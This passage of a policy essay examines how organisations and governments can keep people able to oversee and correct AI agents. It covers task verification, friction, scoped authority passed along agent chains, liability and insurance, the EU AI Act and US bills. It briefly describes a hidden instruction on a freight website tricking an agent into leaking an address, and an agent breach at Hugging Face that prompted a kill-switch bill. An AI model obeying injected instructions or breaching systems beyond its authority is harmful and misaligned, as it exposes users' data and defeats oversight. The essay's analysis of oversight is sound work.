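The rule also assumes that the firm bears the whole loss. If it bears only a fifth, its thresholds rise fivefold, to $2,000 and $16,250, and it will stop skimming the $1,000 orders even though society would be better off if it continued.

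### Verification that adds something

*Intelligent AI Delegation* recommends deciding how to verify a task before delegating it. If the result would be too subjective or expensive to check, the system splits the task until it can check each part. For example, a manufacturer could ask an agent to collect three quotes, confirm the safety certificates and have a laboratory test ten sample parts, instead of asking it to find a good supplier.

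Splitting work into parts that can be checked separately gives reviewers much less to judge, but every part can pass while the overall choice is bad. A supplier with a fair price and excellent samples might be about to go bankrupt. It also favours goals that people can measure, which is how proxies cause trouble in the first place.

Tomašev and colleagues list several ways to verify the parts. The client can inspect the result or hire an outside auditor. A zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method, can show that a program ran correctly on private data without revealing the data, but it can't show that it was the right program. Several agents can also answer separately, and only those that agree with the majority get paid. This is risky if most of the agents share a blind spot, because an agent that answers correctly would then go unpaid.

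All of this takes time and computing power, so Tomašev and colleagues worry that safety could become a luxury good. They want a minimum level of reliability for every user.

### Friction and practice

In CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*, Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, argues for "strategic friction". She thinks some friction is good because it draws attention to problems people would otherwise overlook, although technology companies usually try to make their products frictionless. She thinks it would also keep people involved in the work at steps chosen in advance. Both AI developers and the organisations that use their systems could build in such steps.

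The manufacturer, for example, could require a buyer to write down their own choice of supplier for next year before the system recommends one. The buyer could then compare the recommendation with that choice. Boudreaux, the RAND researcher, told RAND that he similarly sets out his own ideas before asking a model anything.

Friction takes time, and too much of it causes the fatigue it was meant to prevent. Tomašev and colleagues would therefore let low-risk work through and ask for a written justification only when the stakes or the uncertainty are high. But AI models are often confident when they are wrong, so confident mistakes might get through without any friction. Mitchell's fixed steps don't have this weakness, but people may get used to them, so using both seems sensible.

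There is little direct evidence that friction helps people catch more mistakes, but some evidence about where to put it. In the annotation experiment with 2,784 people, participants corrected the AI less often when correcting took extra effort. Friction should therefore make it harder to approve something without thinking, but never harder to object, as happens when a prompt takes one click to accept and a written paragraph to reject.

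Mitchell also warns that people who stop practising a skill will lose it, and that nobody will then be able to fix the system when it fails. *Intelligent AI Delegation* suggests giving people some tasks that AI would normally do, purely to maintain their skills. Junior staff would get tasks just beyond their ability, and AI would help them less as they improved.

Keeping clerks in practice could be cheap for the manufacturer. If they handle 5% of orders at $8 each instead of 50 cents, it costs an extra $375 per 1,000 orders. The practice will do little good if they only get easy orders. The studies of doctors don't show how much practice is enough, so the firm would have to test its staff. It could test both the staff and the fallback by switching the system off for a day without warning the clerks and counting how many orders still go out correctly.

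### Passing authority down a chain

Agents increasingly delegate to other agents, which makes it harder to know who allowed what. Suppose a buyer at the manufacturer asks agent A to buy motors. A asks another company's agent, B, to find a supplier, and B asks a third company's agent, C, to compare freight prices. *Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes that each agent pass on only the authority the next one needs.

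| Agent | What it may do | Until | Answers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Spend up to $20,000 with approved suppliers | Friday | The buyer |
| B | Request quotes and reserve stock worth up to $2,000 | Wednesday | A |
| C | Read the delivery address and the weight of the motors | Tonight | B |

If a hidden instruction on a freight website tricks C, C might leak the address, but it can't order anything. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) gives a formal method for adding this kind of narrowing, time-limited authority to an organisation's existing access rules. In *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), a responsible person issues each agent a digital credential that lists its permissions and expires on a set date. The person can revoke the credential early if the agent misbehaves.

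When agent A delegates work to B, and B delegates part of it to C, each agent is accountable to the one that gave it the work. B checks C's work and sends A a signed report. A then checks B's work, including whether B verified C's. If a wrong freight price costs the manufacturer money, the manufacturer can claim against B even if C made the mistake, and B can then claim against C. Software can't pay damages, so a person or company must be liable for each agent.

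A buyer can't realistically audit an agent five steps down a chain of delegation. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose "liability firebreaks", points in the chain where an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down or stop and ask the buyer for new authority. The first option protects the buyer only if the company behind the agent can afford to pay.

An agent can stay within the limits of its authority and still misunderstand what the buyer wants. If each agent has a 95% chance of passing on the buyer's intention correctly, the chance that all five handovers in a chain are correct is about 77%. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to question unclear requests instead of carrying out any request that breaks no rule. *Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)* (2026) offers a formal way to divide responsibility for an error among the agents in a chain, which could help settle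 claims.

These frameworks are designs, and *Intelligent AI Delegation* includes no trial of its own. It found that popular standards for connecting agents lacked important parts in early 2026. For example, Google's A2A standard accepted a task as complete without verification. The AP2 payment standard could cap an agent's spending but had no way to check the quality of the work or recover the money.

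### Liability and insurance

The engineering firm that did not verify its bridge plan saved money because towns and drivers would pay for most of any damage. Liability would make the firm pay for that damage, but only up to the value of its assets.

Suppose a company with $5 million in assets uses an AI system that has a 1% chance each year of causing $50 million of harm. Proper review would cost $200,000 a year and cut the chance to 0.2%.

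| Expected yearly cost | Without review | With review | Saved by review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to everyone | $500,000 | $100,000 | $400,000 |
| What an uninsured company pays | $50,000 | $10,000 | $40,000 |
| Insurance premium that just covers the harm | $500,000 | $100,000 | $400,000 |

Review benefits society more than it costs, but an uninsured company would skip it because bankruptcy caps its losses at $5 million. If the law required full insurance, spending $200,000 on review would save the company $400,000 in premiums. The insurer would also have a reason to check whether the review was happening.

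Insurers need data on past losses to set such a premium, and there is little for AI agents. They may also refuse to cover a fault in a widely used model, since thousands of customers could claim at once. Harm that takes years to appear is hard to trace to a single decision. Liability could even make oversight worse if firms respond by naming an employee on every approval without giving that person time to check it.

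Lawmakers have begun to consider liability. A Senate draft from September 2026 would give AI companies a duty of care (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) assesses another blueprint and finds that liability for severe harms would give that blueprint's other duties their force. But the blueprint states this liability only as a single principle, and someone still has to turn it into a standard that courts can apply.

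### Europe's human oversight duty

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Supervisors must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The article also says they should be able to stay aware of automation bias.

The duty hasn't started yet, and the EU postponed it in 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new date for most high-risk uses as 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026. The law firm Cobalt says these uses include recruitment, credit scoring, education and border control, and that the technical standards companies need weren't ready. For AI in products such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028.

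The law firm Slaughter and May explains that systems already on the market by then are mostly exempt until someone significantly changes their design. A bank could therefore keep using an older credit-scoring system for years. The manufacturer's purchasing system probably wouldn't count as high-risk.

Article 14 correctly identifies automation bias as a problem, but making supervisors aware of it is a weak defence. The operator in Tempe had a brake and a steering wheel and knew the rules, but did not prevent the crash. A stronger version of the article would require companies to show that their supervisors catch mistakes.

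### Bills in the United States

Congress hasn't passed a law on the most advanced AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious proposals as of 4 December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. A fourth bill deals only with shutting systems down.

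| Bill | What sets it apart | Status |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model | Introduced in the Senate |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators work inside AI companies, and developers are liable for their models' unintended actions against others | Discussion draft |
| FRONTIER Act | Least prescriptive, with no binding federal safety standards | Introduced in July, since revised |
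| AI Kill Switch Act | Companies must keep the ability to stop their systems | In a House committee |

These bills mostly regulate developers. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the July version of the FRONTIER Act would give the lightest duties to companies that only use other firms' AI tools. Blocking dangerous models would not help if a hospital stopped checking the safe model it uses.

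The Kill Switch Act also shows how hard it is to define the right trigger, and Wiener pointed out that an off switch is of little use to people who don't know when to press it. The bill followed a breach at Hugging Face by an agent built on OpenAI's models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers only systems that companies offer to others, and only incidents outside structured tests. The breach began inside a test, with a model OpenAI hadn't released, so the bill might not have covered it.

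The proposal most relevant to the slow handover of control to AI is the Stop Rogue AI Act, which two representatives announced in September. It would have a federal standards agency write guidelines on how organisations should track their AI agents and monitor the agents' actions, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Democrats would still need about 31 more votes in the House and 11 in the Senate to override a veto by President Trump. California, whose legislature returns on 7 December, may move first. Wiblin explains in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that the state's government has recommended emergency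 shutdown orders and continuous independent evaluation of the major AI companies, though none of this is law.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

AI companies have begun to accept some outside scrutiny. Zvi's *AI #197* notes that OpenAI has announced it is allowing at least some form of embedded evaluators, who work inside the company. In September 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump that includes having internal and external auditors assess safety, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

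An evaluator inside a company can see things that a test of the finished product would miss, such as warnings that managers ignored. But companies host these evaluators voluntarily and could end the arrangement if they disliked the findings. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a law requiring embedded evaluators with access similar to an employee's, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. The White House has told the leading developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, Hashim and colleagues report.

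There may not be enough qualified evaluators. The US government's AI testing centre gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, according to AP's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that, with only about five leading developers, government staff could do the assessments faster and more independently than private firms. No government could place an evaluator in every firm that uses AI, so this remedy can't cover most of the control being handed to AI systems.

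### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed an international agreement called the Manchester Compact. The first of its four guardrails is that AI does what people want and that people "can tell when it is going wrong and step in", in the words of 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. This guardrail resembles the three abilities the manufacturer needs to control its purchasing. The other guardrails are openness about risks, independent checks on developers and use of AI for the public good.

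So far the compact has a set of principles but no treaty text. Burnham wants the G20, a group of the largest economies, to agree to it at a summit in Manchester on 27–28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards*. The UK AI Security Institute plans to publish proposed technical standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

*The G20's Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race* (Turobov, 2025) notes that the G20's 2019 AI principles are non-binding. Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails. A G20 compact could still be useful if its standards include a test of whether people can notice a fault and step in, because national regulators could adopt that test without waiting for a treaty.

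### What a government could track

Override rates, one of the indicators Boudreaux suggests, are easy to collect but can mislead. Suppose caseworkers at a benefits office override 8% of an AI system's recommendations, and 2% two years later.

| | Recommendations that are wrong | Share of those that caseworkers catch | Override rate | Wrong decisions that reach the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10% | 80% | 8% | 2% |
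| Later, if the system improved | 2.5% | 80% | 2% | 0.5% |
| Later, if supervision eroded | 10% | 20% | 2% | 8% |

The last two rows have the same override rate, but 16 times as many wrong decisions reach the public in the final row as in the one above it. An auditor could tell the two cases apart by planting known mistakes.

The time allowed per decision is easier to interpret than the override rate. If a claim takes ten minutes to read and caseworkers have 90 seconds, they can't be checking it properly, however often they override the system. A regulator could also ask hospitals and banks how long they can operate without their AI systems, and have them prove it in a drill. National statistics could record which kinds of work people have stopped doing.

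These figures are more useful as warnings than as targets. If a government required an override rate of 5%, caseworkers would soon reject good recommendations to reach it. RAND is developing "agency audits" that would assess how each new model might affect human decision-making. Developers already test new models for other dangers, such as helping people carry out cyberattacks, so these audits could become part of that testing.

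### Can anyone afford oversight?

The main objection to all these remedies is that they put whoever pays for them at a competitive disadvantage. CBS News gives the example of a fictional firm, Hammer Co., whose chief executive wants to keep the staff. A competitor buys robots that make cheaper hammers, most customers don't care who made them, and Hammer Co. must buy robots too or close.

The example is less persuasive about oversight than about jobs, because oversight needs far fewer people than production. Suppose the robots cut the cost of a hammer from $10 to $4, and a few supervisors, regular drills and a fallback add 20 cents. Hammer Co. could then sell hammers for $4.20 and still be able to correct its robots. Most of its workers would still lose their jobs and the influence those jobs gave them.

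Some oversight also saves more money than it costs. In the purchasing example, a rival that dropped all review would save $330 per 1,000 orders but lose $4,950 more to mistakes. Competition should favour the firm that keeps checking, provided each firm bears its own losses and survives long enough for those losses to appear.

The objection is stronger when the losses fall on other people or arrive years later. A rival that doesn't spend the extra 20 cents can undercut Hammer Co. by 5%, which may be enough to win most customers for identical hammers. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want "safety floors", checks that nobody may skip for certain kinds of work, such as financial transactions and health data. A floor puts every firm in the same position, as a rule on reviewers would for the two bookkeeping firms. But it works only if an inspector can tell whether someone checked the work or just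 signed it off, which planted mistakes can also help with.

Voluntary restraint is less reliable. Amodei says that Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. This shows that a leading company can accept some delay, but a company struggling to catch up might not.

National rules can cover foreign firms that sell in the country, as the EU AI Act does, but they can't protect exporters from less careful rivals in foreign markets. The problem is worst in war, where an army that waits for human decisions may lose to one that doesn't, and no regulator has authority over both sides. Each side would need a way to verify that the other was keeping people in charge.
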